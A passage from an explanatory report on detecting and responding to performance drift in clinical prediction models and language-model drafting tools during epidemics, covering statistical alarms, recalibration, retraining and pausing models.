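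Small hospitals can detect changes better by comparing fewer numbers. In most of the simulations, the model's 14 outputs alone were nearly as sensitive as the outputs and the image summary combined. Counting something already in the record can be even more sensitive. A rise from 50% to 70% men between two groups of 500 patients is more than six standard errors, so counting the men would immediately detect the change that the image test missed. However, someone has to think of the right thing to count, and each extra weekly count makes a false alarm more likely.

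Hospitals can also pool their data. Ten hospitals of this size would collect 4,000 images in 20 days, but a fault at only one of them would be harder to detect.

### One rise in alerts, two explanations

Suppose a model flags 80% of patients who have a disease and 10% of those who do not. If one patient in ten has the disease, the model flags 17% of all patients. During an outbreak, the share flagged rises to 31%. With 200 patients in each period, a two-sample test would detect a rise of this size about nine times in ten. The table shows two events that could have caused the rise.

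| Per 1,000 patients | Before | Disease became more common | False alarms became more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 300 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 80 | 240 | 80 |
| Missed | 20 | 60 | 20 |
| Wrongly flagged | 90 | 70 | 230 |
| Total flagged | 170 | 310 | 310 |
| Share of flagged patients who have the disease | 47% | 77% | 26% |

If the disease has become more common, the model is working as before and the hospital needs more beds. If it has not, the false-positive rate has risen from 10% to about 26%, and three-quarters of the alerts are now wrong. Perhaps a different infection is causing similar symptoms. The hospital sees 310 flagged patients in both cases, although it should respond to them quite differently. The alert counts from the 24 American hospitals in spring 2020 are ambiguous in the same way.

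Some methods also estimate how common the disease has become. *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) describes black-box shift detection as assuming that patients with and without the disease look the same as before (a pure label shift). Under that assumption, if the model flags 31% of patients, and is known to flag 80% of those with the disease and 10% of those without it, the estimated share with the disease is (31% − 10%) ÷ (80% − 10%) = 30%. If false alarms increased instead, the same calculation still gives 30%, three times the true figure.

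The flagged share can also stay the same while the model fails. If the disease becomes three times as common and the model now detects only a third of cases, it flags 10% of patients correctly and 7% wrongly. The total is 17%, the same as before the outbreak. A test on the flagged share would therefore not detect the failure.

A few labels help distinguish the two explanations. If doctors examine 50 randomly chosen flagged patients, they should find about 39 with the disease under the first explanation and about 13 under the second. The doctors would also have to examine some unflagged patients to estimate how many cases the model misses, which is one purpose of an audit sample.

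### Looking only for harmful change

Staff who receive an alarm for every change in the data soon stop responding. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) reviewed 94 studies of monitoring in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* and identified this alert fatigue as one of the main problems practitioners report. Some newer methods try to detect only the changes that make a model worse.

One approach is to compare the predictions of several models that fit the same training data about equally well. The models mostly agree on patients like those in the training data, because the data largely determine the predictions for such patients. They can differ more on unfamiliar patients, so growing disagreement suggests that the deployed model's predictions are becoming less reliable.

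Nguyen and colleagues turned this idea into a monitor called D3M. They train the last layer of a neural network to produce a range of plausible outputs, from which D3M draws many alternative sets of predictions. Before deployment, D3M takes a sample of patients from the same population as the training data. For each alternative set, it calculates the disagreement rate, which is the share of patients whose predictions differ from the deployed model's, and it keeps the highest rate. It repeats this on many samples to find how high that rate normally goes. During deployment, it does the same with an equal number of recent patients and raises an alarm if their highest rate is above, say, 90% of those recorded before deployment.

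Suppose that in nine out of ten of the earlier samples, the highest rate was at most 8 patients in 50. If it is 13 in 50 this week, that triggers an alarm. Even if nothing has changed, about one batch in ten should trigger a false alarm.

The researchers tested D3M on changes they knew had made models worse. In the heart disease data and the lymph node slides, the recent cases came from different hospitals than the training cases. The table shows how often each method detected the change from 10 or 50 cases, with the false-alarm rate set at 10%. Detectron is an earlier disagreement method that needs the original training data and further training during use.

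| Method | Heart disease, 10 cases | Heart disease, 50 cases | Lymph node slides, 10 cases | Lymph node slides, 50 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D3M | 38% | 69% | 89% | 99% |
| Detectron | 24% | 82% | 97% | 96% |
| MMD with a learned similarity measure | 9% | 27% | 42% | 69% |
| Black-box shift detection | 13% | 46% | 16% | 87% |

Both disagreement methods did well with very few cases, but a move to another hospital is an abrupt change, and detecting a gradual one would probably take more cases. D3M's results were also erratic. On the heart disease data, its detection rate was lower with 20 cases (25%) than with 10, and with 50 cases the rate had a standard deviation of 33 percentage points across ten runs. A hospital would install only one version, so it could get a good detector or a poor one.

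The best evidence that D3M ignores harmless change comes from hospital records. The researchers trained a model to predict death within 14 days on data from before 2018, then applied it to data from later six-month periods. Its performance barely dropped, and D3M raised few alarms. In a second experiment, they trained the model on patients aged 18 to 52, then added older patients. Performance fell and D3M detected the change, but so did all the other methods.

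D3M's theory assumes no concept shift. This is a serious limitation in an epidemic, because models trained on last winter's patients may agree with each other about this winter's patients and still be wrong. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) points out that covariate shift and concept shift often occur together in clinical data, because a new practice or coding standard can change both the inputs and the definition of the outcome.

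Even without concept shift, disagreement shows only that a model may be wrong. Nguyen and colleagues offer a proof that disagreement implies a rise in errors, but its conditions appear impossible to meet. The proof requires disagreement to increase by at least twice the total variation distance between the old and new patients. That distance is the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. Disagreement between the two models about a patient is such an event, so its probability cannot increase by more than that distance. The case for using D3M to detect harm therefore depends on its experiments.

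### Separating changed patients from broken data

An input can change because the patients are different or because a computer system records them differently. Troponin tests at Mayo, for example, appeared to decline because of a new laboratory code. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) shows why the distinction matters, using a model that predicts which customers will leave a music streaming service. Customers who listen less are more likely to leave. If a database fault wrongly records customers' listening as zero, the model receives similar inputs, but those customers are no more likely to leave than before.

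They compared two existing ways of estimating performance without labels. One reweights old, labelled customers so that as a group they resemble the current ones. The other assumes that the recorded inputs changed while the outcomes did not. The table shows how far each estimate was from the true F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value.

| What changed | Assume F1 is unchanged | Reweight old customers | Assume outcomes are unchanged |
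|---|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked when its assumption was right. When both changes happened together, both methods did worse than assuming that nothing had happened.

Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both changes in old cases whose outcomes are known. Suppose a new code removes troponin results from 30% of a hospital's records this winter, and the share of patients over 65 rises from 20% last winter to 40%. An analyst takes last winter's patients, deletes troponin from a random 30% of them, and fills the gaps as the live system does. She then gives each patient over 65 a weight of 2 (40% ÷ 20%) and each younger patient a weight of 0.75 (60% ÷ 80%), so that last winter's group has this winter's age mix.

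When she runs the model on these altered records, it detects 60% of cases, which is her estimate of its current sensitivity. She then puts the troponin results back, keeps the new weights and runs it again. If it now detects 72%, repairing the code should raise sensitivity by about 12 percentage points. She can calculate both figures before any of this winter's outcomes are known.

The researchers tested the method by adding faults to real datasets. Across 12 public datasets with missing values, the average error in the estimated F1 was 4.8 percentage points if they assumed no change, 4.0 if they only reweighted and 2.6 if they reproduced both changes. With missing values in data on loan defaults, however, assuming no change gave a slightly smaller error in F1 than the method did (2.9 points against 3.4).

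It may be most useful for deciding what to repair first. In a simulated 12 weeks at the streaming service, one fault affected many customer records in week 6, but repairing it would have helped little. An altered list of payment types was doing more damage. By week 12, restoring out-of-date listening data would have lowered F1.

In week 8 of the same demonstration, the method missed a sharp drop in performance. The share of customers leaving had nearly doubled within a week. The researchers did not establish the cause, but an epidemic could easily produce a similar jump. Reweighting reproduces only changes in the characteristics that the analyst includes and, like D3M, assumes no concept shift.

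The method also depends on someone finding the fault first. The researchers simulated all the faults, and in the main experiments they assumed that staff had already identified them. When they left some faults unidentified, the estimates became worse. They have not yet tried the method in a working system.

### Monitoring language models

A language model that drafts situation reports or clinical notes needs different checks. Its output is text, so a change in its average output may be weak evidence of whether the text is right. The supplier may also update the model without changing the product's name. An agency can run a fixed set of test questions, record every version change, and have experts grade samples of real drafts.

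For the fixed test, the agency could prepare 50 packets of old emails and data tables, each with a list of facts that the draft must contain. One such fact might be the forecast of 140 intensive care beds, with its range of 90 to 210. Every morning the system would draft a report from each packet, and the agency would count the complete drafts. Simple software can check for the numbers. Because a language model can write different text from the same material, staff need to know how much the count normally varies. If ten trial runs before the emergency gave between 46 and 49 complete drafts, a count of 41 would be worth investigating.

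The version record should cover the model, the full prompt, the settings, and any tools or document collections the system uses. Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues point out in *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) that a change in any of these can change a system's behaviour, as can a new template for the records it reads. If test results drop the day after the log shows a new prompt, staff know to check the prompt first. They can also rerun the fixed test before accepting an update.

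Old packets cannot show how the system handles a new disease, so experts also have to grade fresh drafts against their sources. A governor may receive only a few situation reports a day, so a person can check all of them. But one supplier's system drafts clinical notes for more than a million patient encounters a week, too many for people to check them all. Suppliers and hospitals therefore use AI judges, which are models that grade another model's text against written criteria.

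Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a test of eight AI judge designs. The judges detected added or altered content well, but did little better than chance at telling a complete note from the same note with one fact removed. In an emergency, such a judge would probably flag a report that gave 240 beds instead of 140, but might pass one that gave 140 and left out the range. Telling the judges to look for completeness did not solve the problem, but detection partly recovered when the researchers checked each fact in the source against the note.

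The results also depend heavily on the judge's instructions. In an audit of three commercial note-writing systems, changing only the instruction raised the share of suspected errors that the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. High agreement with experts can be misleading. If 5 drafts in 100 are unsafe, a judge that passes every draft agrees with the experts 95% of the time but catches no unsafe drafts.

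The judge can drift too. Abou Mrad and colleagues recommend checking for this by having it re-grade a stored set of texts that clinicians have already graded. These texts never change, so a change in their scores suggests that the judge has drifted. Staff can use this check together with the daily packets and the fresh drafts to narrow down the cause of a problem.

| What staff observe | Most likely cause |
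|---|---|
| The judge's scores change on stored drafts | The judge has changed |
| Fewer daily test drafts contain the required facts | The drafting system has changed |
| Experts find more errors in fresh drafts, while the other two results are steady | The incoming material has changed, or the fixed tests do not cover the problem |

There is less evidence for these procedures than for the statistical tests for risk scores. Abou Mrad and colleagues describe their requirements as proposals that still need testing, and 19 of their 66 references are preprints. Researchers are also working on ways to monitor models with fewer expert grades. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a limited number of labelled outputs with more unlabelled ones, and its test cases include a language model with an AI judge.

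## When should an alarm be raised, and what should follow it?

A team that monitors a model gets new results every day, such as p-values, alert counts and cases that experts have checked, and someone has to decide which of them call for action. If the team reacts to every unusual day, staff will soon ignore its alarms, but if it waits until there is no doubt, the wave may be over. The team can respond in several ways, of which switching the model off is the most drastic.

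### Why daily testing misleads

Suppose a hospital tests every day whether a model's error rate has risen, and treats a p-value below 0.05 as an alarm. If nothing has changed, the chance of a false alarm on any one day is 5%. Over a month of thirty independent tests, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%. A hospital that monitors ten models this way should expect about 15 false alarms a month.

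Tests on overlapping data are not independent. If each test covers the last 14 days of patients, today's test shares 13 days with yesterday's, so false alarms tend to cluster. The chance of at least one false alarm in a month is then lower than 79%, but still well above 5%. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, showed how repeated testing adds errors, using simulated data whose true average never changed. They calculated an ordinary lower confidence bound, designed to be wrong 10% of the time, and it was wrong in 10% of simulations at any single sample size. When they recalculated it as data accumulated, the share of simulations in which it had been wrong at least once soon passed 10%.

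The simplest correction is to make each daily test stricter. Dividing 5% by 30 gives a daily level of 0.17%, which keeps the month's risk of a false alarm at or below 5% even if the tests overlap. But testing each day's cases separately ignores the evidence from earlier days. A model that makes slightly too many errors every day may never have a day bad enough to trigger the alarm, even though two weeks of such days would be convincing evidence of a problem.

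### Adding up small excesses

The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, is an old method from factory quality control that keeps this evidence. Its formula is

S(today) = max(0, S(yesterday) + x − k), with an alarm when S reaches h

Here x is the number of errors found today, k is an allowance, usually midway between an acceptable and an unacceptable number of errors, and h is the alarm threshold. S starts at zero and can't go below it, so a long run of good days doesn't offset later bad ones.

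Suppose experts check ten randomly chosen predictions a day. They normally find one error (10%), and the hospital considers three (30%) unacceptable, so k is 2. The hospital sets h at 4. If the experts find 1, 3, 4, 2 and 3 errors on five successive days, S is 0, 1, 3, 3 and then 4, and the alarm sounds on the fifth day.

The table compares the chart with rules that use only one day's data at a time. The figures follow from the binomial distribution, and detection times count the first day at the higher error rate as day one.

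| Alarm rule | Average days between false alarms | Average days to detect a rise to 20% | Average days to detect a rise to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more errors in a day | 14 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| 4 or more errors in a day | 78 | 8.3 | 2.9 |
| 5 or more errors in a day | 612 | 30 | 6.7 |
| CUSUM, h = 3 | 272 | 10 | 3.3 |
| CUSUM, h = 4 | 1,253 | 16 | 4.3 |

The chart with h at 4 does better than the five-error rule on every measure, but it still involves a trade-off between false alarms and delay. If h is lowered from 4 to 3, the chart detects a large rise a day sooner and a small one six days sooner, but the hospital gets a false alarm about every nine months instead of every three and a half years.

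In an epidemic, a day's delay does more harm than usual and a real fault is more likely, so a lower line makes sense. The right line also depends on what happens when S reaches it. If experts simply check 30 cases the next day instead of ten, a false alarm wastes little effort. A hospital could use both lines, checking more cases at 3 and changing how staff use the model at 4.

### Bounds that hold at every moment

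To set up the chart, the hospital has to know the model's normal error rate and choose the size of the rise it wants to detect. Podkopaev and Ramdas's method allows for uncertainty about the normal rate. Before deployment, the team calculates an upper bound, U, on the model's error rate from a set of labelled cases. During deployment, it calculates a lower bound, L, on the average error rate so far, and updates it as labels arrive. It raises an alarm when

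L > U + ε

where ε is the rise that the team is willing to tolerate, such as 5 percentage points. If the true average never rises by more than ε, the chance that the monitor will ever raise an alarm is at most a chosen value, such as 5%, however often anyone looks. The team can divide this 5% equally between the two bounds.

The hard part is a lower bound that holds at every moment at once. A simple way to get one is to give each look at the data a share of the permitted 2.5%, with smaller shares for later looks:

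L = average error so far − √( ln(π²t² / (6 × 0.025)) / 2n )

where t is the number of looks so far and n is the number of labelled cases. Suppose the model was wrong on 12% of 1,000 labelled cases before deployment. A standard formula, Hoeffding's inequality, gives a margin of 4.3 points, so U is 16.3%, and with a tolerance of 5 points L has to exceed 21.3%. After 20 days with 50 labelled cases a day, L lies 7.1 points below the average error, so the monitor stays silent until that average passes 28.4%.

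A monitor that waits for the error rate to more than double is not much use in an epidemic. This simple version is so cautious partly because it ignores how much successive checks have in common. Podkopaev and Ramdas use sharper bounds that also account for how much the errors vary. In their main simulation, the margin on the pre-deployment error rate was about 2.5 percentage points with 1,000 cases, and the sharper bounds detected harmful changes sooner with the same protection against false alarms.

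Because the method tracks errors, it can avoid raising alarms over harmless changes. In one experiment, the researchers took a network trained on clean images of handwritten digits and tested it on altered images, including blurred digits, digits with a zigzag drawn over them and digits moved within the frame. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate beyond the tolerance, although to a person this is arguably the mildest alteration. A test for any change in the images might well have raised an alarm for every kind of alteration.

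The method has two drawbacks in an emergency. It cannot react before the labels arrive, so a model that predicts death within 28 days has a delay of up to four weeks. It also tracks the average since deployment, so a long good period can mask a sudden decline. Suppose a model's error rate is 12% for 100 days and then doubles to 24%. With equal numbers of cases each day, the average since deployment does not pass 17% until 72 days later.

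A team can avoid this masking by starting a new test every day and raising an alarm as soon as any test does, but this weakens the guarantee against false alarms. Podkopaev and Ramdas cite a 1971 result that the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps, where δ is each test's false-alarm probability. With δ at 5% and one step a day, that guarantees an average of only 20 days before a false alarm. Guaranteeing 1,000 days requires a δ of 0.1%, which makes every test slower to react. For a related method, *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay varies inversely with the rise in error, so larger rises are detected sooner on average.

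### Combining machine estimates with a few expert labels

Experts have little time to label cases during an emergency. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, published in February 2026, extends Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor so that a few labels go further. A second model estimates the missing labels, cheaply but imperfectly. Experts label a small random sample, and the cases in that sample show how far the machine's estimate is off. The corrected error rate is

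estimated error on the unlabelled cases + (true error − estimated error on the checked cases)

Suppose a second model estimates the probability that each of the first model's predictions is wrong. These probabilities average 12% on 1,000 unlabelled cases and 13% on 50 cases that experts have checked. The experts find that 20% of the predictions they checked are wrong, so the second model's estimate is 7 points too low. Adding those 7 points to the 12% gives a corrected error rate of 19%. If the first model's normal error rate was 12%, the second model's estimate alone would not have shown any increase.

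The 19% is uncertain because the correction comes from only 50 cases. If the machine's probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2 and a correlation of 0.6 with the real errors, the 95% interval runs from about 10% to 28%. The 50 expert labels alone would give 20%, with an interval from 9% to 31%. Using the machine's probabilities therefore narrows the interval about as much as 25 extra expert checks would. The figure could still be above 12% by chance, so the team would have to combine several days' results before concluding that the model had become worse. Adding another 10,000 unlabelled cases would hardly narrow the interval, since nearly all the uncertainty comes from the 50 checked ones.

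The correction works only if the checked cases are an audit sample drawn at random from the same stream. The quality of the second model matters less, because the method weights that model's estimates by how useful they have been so far. If the weight is zero, the method uses only the expert labels, which give a figure of 20% in the example.

The researchers tested the method on images to which they gradually added noise, with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each time step. The true average error passed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's method, while a method that used no labels never raised one during the test. They also monitored a small language model as it answered questions, some of them medical. Its average error passed the limit at step 280, and the alarms came at about steps 500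 and 530. The average alarm came earlier with a better second model, at step 450 with GPT-4.1 compared with step 509 with the weakest model they tried.

The new method saves 30 or 40 expert labels, which is useful but modest. Its alarm on the images still came 160 labels after the error had passed the limit, and an agency whose experts label five cases a day would need about a month to collect that many. The default settings also allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, and a hospital that wanted a lower chance would have to wait longer for the alarm.

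### From the alarm to its cause

Before changing a model, a team should check whether the fault lies in the model's input data. Faust and colleagues published a sample of the errors in their palliative care score at Mayo between 2019 and 2023, and most were technical, such as a delayed overnight database update, an unannounced server restart and a certificate change. Retraining would not have fixed any of these. Retraining on faulty data can also do harm, because the new model will be wrong once someone repairs the fault.

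Davis, Embí and Matheny (2024), in *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools*, recommend watching for planned changes, such as software updates and new clinical guidelines, and adjusting the affected models in advance. They treat user complaints as a last resort, because by the time users complain, patients may have been at risk and staff may have lost trust in the model. The Michigan pause in April 2020 followed such complaints.

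Four people at Mayo took monthly turns to check the monitoring platform every Monday and Thursday, which usually took 5 to 10 minutes. On that schedule, a fault that appeared on a Thursday evening during an epidemic could affect four days of decisions, so such a team would probably need to check daily. Faust and colleagues also warn that one person may dismiss a 5% shift that another wants to fix immediately. A team can avoid this argument during an outbreak by agreeing on its responses beforehand.

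The table lists the main responses from mildest to most severe. The speeds are rough estimates.

| Response | Evidence that justifies it | How fast it works | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn users | An alarm without a known cause, or scores that are out of date | Minutes | Trust, if warnings are frequent or vague |
| Change the threshold | Expert checks show too many missed cases or false alarms, but the ranking is sound | Hours | Staff workload |
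| Recalibrate | Stated risks no longer match outcomes, but the ranking is sound | Days to weeks after outcomes arrive | Accuracy once conditions return to normal |
| Retrain | The ranking has become worse and stays worse, and the data are sound | Weeks to months | Accuracy for patients unlike the recent ones |
| Restrict use | Errors are concentrated in one group of patients or one site | Hours | Consistency of care between groups |
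| Pause and use the fallback | An essential input is missing, or the model does worse than the fallback | Minutes, if staff have practised | Detection of cases that only the model would have caught |

A team does not have to work through these in order. If an essential input disappears, it should pause the model at once.

### Warnings and thresholds

Mayo used four colours for its warnings to clinical staff. Blue meant normal operation, and green meant a small change to the tool's layout. Yellow meant that performance might have declined, for example because the scores were a day old, and that staff should use their discretion. Red meant that staff should not use the tool until the team had fixed it.

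The yellow message leaves much of the judgement to a nurse or doctor who knows less about the fault than the monitoring team does. A more useful warning would specify whether the score is too high or too low, and for which patients, for example "since Monday, this score has understated the risk for patients with breathing problems". Even then, the wrong score stays on the screen, and some staff will keep using it.

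Changing the threshold changes what staff do without changing the model. In the invented ward from the first section, where an epidemic doubled everyone's risk, lowering the threshold from 15% to 7.5% would select the 100 middle-group patients that same day. It would also raise the number of patients under close observation from 100 to 200, and the ward may not have enough nurses. The score would still show 10% for a patient whose true risk is 20%, which would mislead anyone who uses it for another purpose, such as talking to the family.

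Hospitals may also raise a threshold when staff can't keep up with the alerts. Before doing so, they should have experts check some patients who fall between the old threshold and the new one, since these patients will no longer trigger an alert.

### Correcting the stated risks

Recalibration keeps the model's ranking of patients and corrects the probabilities. The usual formula is

ln(p′ / (1 − p′)) = a + b × ln(p / (1 − p))

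where p is the old probability and p′ the corrected one. If b is 1, the formula multiplies every patient's odds by the same factor, eᵃ. In the earlier example in which an outbreak multiplied all the odds by 2.25, a is the natural logarithm of 2.25, or 0.81. Changing b as well makes all the predictions more extreme or less extreme.

*Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* (Levy, Coppa and colleagues, 2022) reports the most detailed test of this in a real epidemic. The team studied 34,912 COVID-19 patients in 12 hospitals of Northwell Health in New York between March 2020 and spring 2022. Their calculator estimates a patient's chance of surviving 28 days from a few measurements at admission, such as age and blood urea nitrogen. They trained it on patients from the first seven weeks, 77% of whom survived. Survival rose to 89% among later patients.

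The calculator ranked later patients almost as well as early ones, with an AUROC of 0.758 compared with 0.772. But the average gap between predicted and actual survival grew from 4.7 to 11.9 percentage points. For a wide range of thresholds, doctors who followed the unchanged calculator would have made worse decisions than if they had applied the best single rule to everyone.

The researchers then automated the updates. A program checked the gap in a window of 2,000 patients, moved the window forward 500 patients at a time, and updated the calculator whenever the gap exceeded 3 points. Changing only *a* reduced the overall gap to 2.1 points, changing both *a* and *b* reduced it to 1.6, and re-estimating the whole calculator with the same inputs reduced it to 1.4. AUROC stayed between 0.749 and 0.755 with all three methods. Most of the benefit therefore came from correcting *a*, which also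 requires data from the fewest patients.

The program ran on past records, but it waited 28 days for each patient's outcome, as it would have to in live use. This delay limits what recalibration can do in a fast-moving wave. The later patients arrived at an average of about 36 a day, so a window of 2,000 covers about eight weeks. With the four-week wait, the oldest patients in the window had arrived almost twelve weeks before the update. One average-sized hospital in that system would need nearly two years to fill the window. Smaller windows react faster but give less precise corrections, and a correction for one wave may be wrong for the next.

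Levy and colleagues say a program like theirs would be cheap to run, but they recommend that a clinician or developer, ideally both, review its updates periodically. Staff also need to know when an update occurs. Otherwise a doctor may see a patient's predicted chance of survival jump overnight and think the patient has improved.

### Retraining after an alarm in Toronto

A model that has started to rank patients wrongly needs retraining, because recalibration cannot repair it. Some researchers have proposed that a drift alarm should trigger retraining automatically. Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, using the records of 143,049 patients on general medical wards in seven Toronto hospitals between 2010 and August 2020. Their model predicts every 24 hours whether a patient will die in hospital within the next two weeks.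 It uses 91 inputs, including laboratory tests, blood transfusions and imaging reports.

Their monitor compared the model's outputs for recent and earlier patients by maximum mean discrepancy, so it did not require records of which patients had died. The researchers had tried several combinations of data summary and statistical test on artificial changes, and this one did best. They ran the test every day on a moving 14-day window. They chose 14 days because the average hospital stay was just under two weeks and because this length balanced having enough cases against reacting quickly.

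The monitor detected differences between age groups, between patients admitted from nursing homes or other hospitals and all other patients, and between types of hospital. A model trained at academic hospitals worked at community hospitals, but the reverse did not hold. The monitor also detected changes in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests, BNP (a marker of heart failure) and D-dimer (a marker of blood clots). Those changes lowered the AUROC for patients with respiratory disease by 0.12. The monitor did not detect a switch to a more sensitive troponin test at two other hospitals.

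When the researchers compared all the pandemic patients with earlier ones, they found no significant change. The 14-day window did detect a change in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Combining several months of patients had apparently diluted a change that lasted a few weeks.

The researchers then simulated 18 months of use, from March 2019 to August 2020, and compared different ways of updating the model. Updating after a drift alarm worked better than updating at fixed intervals. The best settings used a p-value threshold of 0.01, a test sample of 1,000 hospital stays and an update interval of 120 days. Each update used the previous 60 days of data, to allow for the time it takes to obtain outcomes. Longer training made the model overfit the recent patients and forget what it had learned from earlier ones.

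Subasri and colleagues conclude that updating the model after an alarm worked better during the pandemic than leaving it unchanged, and this may well be true. But the gain in AUROC they report, 0.44, can hardly be right. The AUROC values they give for groups of diagnoses range from 0.75 to 0.87. Even if the updated model had scored 0.87, the unchanged one would have scored 0.43, worse than guessing.

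The researchers also seem to have chosen the best settings using the same 18 months of data on which they report the gain, which would make the gain look larger than it would be on new data. Daily tests at the 0.01 level would give five or six false alarms over that period if nothing had changed. An interval of 120 days could also be longer than a whole wave, so the update might come too late for the patients it was meant to help. The Munich neural network did worse after retraining on first-wave data, which is another reason not to replace a model after an alarm without a human check.

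### Models that spoil their own training data

The researchers ran the Toronto model on old records, so it never influenced anyone's care. A model in real use changes what happens to patients, and those changes end up in the data for its next version.

Suppose that of 100 patients with a certain pattern of test results, 40 would die without extra treatment. A model flags all 100, doctors intervene, and only 20 die. A new version trained on those records gives such patients a 20% risk of death. If doctors intervene only when the risk is at least 30%, the new version flags none of the next 100 such patients, and 40 die. The new version is worse because the treatment prompted by the old one lowered the death rate in the training data.

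Akhil Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York simulated such effects with data from 130,000 intensive care admissions in two health systems. They used models that predict death and acute kidney injury during the first five days. ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* reports the results of three scenarios.

| Scenario | Effect |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity |
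| A hospital uses a model that predicts kidney injury, then builds one that predicts death | The model that predicts death lost 8% to 15% of its specificity |
| A hospital introduces both models at the same time | Each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28% |

Specificity is the share of patients without the event whom the model does not flag, so lower specificity means more false alarms. The results for the two models together show a risk for hospitals that introduce several tools in a hurry. The tools can make each other's predictions wrong even if each performed well in its own trial.

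The damage in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors act on the predictions and how well the treatment works, and a simulation has to assume both. The wide ranges suggest that these assumptions strongly affect the results. HealthDay's *No Universally Effective Model Updating Approach Available in ICU Setting* (2023) reports that no method of updating the models preserved performance in every case. According to ACP Internist, Vaid and colleagues advise developers to simulate their updating plan at each hospital before using it there.

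They also recommend recording when a prediction influenced a decision, because most proposed remedies need that information. In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid urges health systems to promptly start tracking the patients affected by predictions. In the example above, developers could see from such a record that doctors had intervened for all 100 patients, and that the 20% death rate was therefore not the risk without treatment. Leaving those patients out of the new training data would not solve the problem, because the new version would have no examples of the pattern it most needs to recognise.

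Retraining therefore needs stronger evidence than an alarm about the data. Before replacing a model, a hospital should have labelled cases showing that the model has become worse at ranking patients by risk, and should test the new version beside the old one on recent patients. If the ranking is still good but the predicted risks are wrong, the Northwell results suggest that recalibration is enough. Recalibration also needs care, because when doctors prevent deaths, an accurate model appears to overstate risk. A program that automatically lowered the predicted risks in response would undo the model's benefit.

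### Restricting use

If the errors are concentrated in one group of patients, a hospital can stop using the model for that group and keep it for everyone else. In Toronto, the change in blood tests made predictions less accurate for respiratory patients at one hospital, so the obvious restriction would have been to hide the score for those patients.

Identifying the group for which a model is performing badly is harder than restricting its use there. If experts check fifty cases spread evenly over five wards, each ward gets ten checks. If they find the model wrong in three of the ten cases on one ward, the 95% interval for its error rate there runs from 7% to 65%. A team that suspects a problem on one ward should check more cases there before restricting the model, unless an error could cause serious harm in the meantime.

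A restriction also leaves two procedures in use, and a nurse who moves between wards has to remember which one applies. In an epidemic, the patients for whom the model fails are likely to be those with the new disease. The restriction would leave these patients without the model, although they may need the most help.

### What a pause costs

Apart from any legal duty to suspend a model, a hospital should pause it when staff would do better with the fallback. Comparing the model with its past performance can lead to the wrong decision. Suppose a hospital treats 20 patients with sepsis a week. Staff recognise 16 of them early when the model is working well, and 12 without it. Drift then reduces the number recognised early with the model to 13. The model has lost most of its value, but pausing it would still mean that one more patient a week got treatment late.

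The alerts also take up nurses' time. If the model produces 200 a week and each takes a nurse ten minutes, pausing it would free about 33 hours of nursing a week. In an overcrowded hospital, those hours might save more patients than the model does. Whether they would depends on numbers that many hospitals don't have, especially how many cases staff would recognise without the model.

A pause in using a model can also last longer than the fault that prompted it. Davis and colleagues point out that staff lose trust in a model when they notice its errors, and that regaining that trust takes a systematic effort to explain what has changed. Updating the model may not restore its performance, in which case someone has to decide whether to keep it.

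During a pause, the hospital can keep the model running without showing staff its predictions. The team can then compare the predictions with outcomes and notice if the model recovers, as one of the Munich models did in the summer of 2020 without retraining. Patients treated during the pause also provide training data that the model has not influenced. The team should decide in advance what would justify switching the model back on, such as two weeks of hidden predictions with an error rate back within the tolerance. Otherwise, the model may stay off long after it has become useful again, or someone may switch it back on because the ward is busy, without checking it first.

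## How can a model's stated range stay reliable when conditions change?

A model might forecast a need for 140 intensive care beds, with a 95% interval of 90 to 210. An official deciding how many beds to prepare may care more about the 210 than the 140, so an interval that is too narrow can do as much harm as a poor central estimate. Forecasters usually derive intervals from past data or past errors, and an emergency can make both misleading. Some methods widen the interval after an outcome falls outside it, but outcomes arrive late, which delays the correction.

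### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose patients occupy 100 intensive care beds today and the number grows by 12% a week, reaching 140 in three weeks. If that growth rate were certain and patients fell ill independently of each other, chance alone would give a 95% interval of about 117 to 163. But if growth could be anywhere from 5% to 20% a week, the central estimate could range from 116 to 173. If ten more beds are occupied today but haven't been reported yet, the forecast is 14 beds too low.

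| Source of uncertainty | Example | Does a typical interval include it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | An outbreak happens to reach a nursing home this week | Yes |
| Limited data | The model learned from only four influenza seasons | Sometimes |
| A wrong model | The model assumes that this strain is as severe as last year's | Only as far as past errors reveal it |
| Wrong or late inputs | Three hospitals have not reported Sunday's admissions | Only if forecasters measured past errors on equally incomplete data |
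| Undecided human responses | The governor has not decided whether to close schools | Rarely |

The uncertainties that grow most in an emergency are mainly in the lower rows of the table, where intervals are least reliable. *Pandemic Resilience* (O'Sullivan, Hupert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, treats flawed data and mistaken assumptions as unavoidable in epidemic modelling and recommends combining several different models.

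### Forecasts and scenarios

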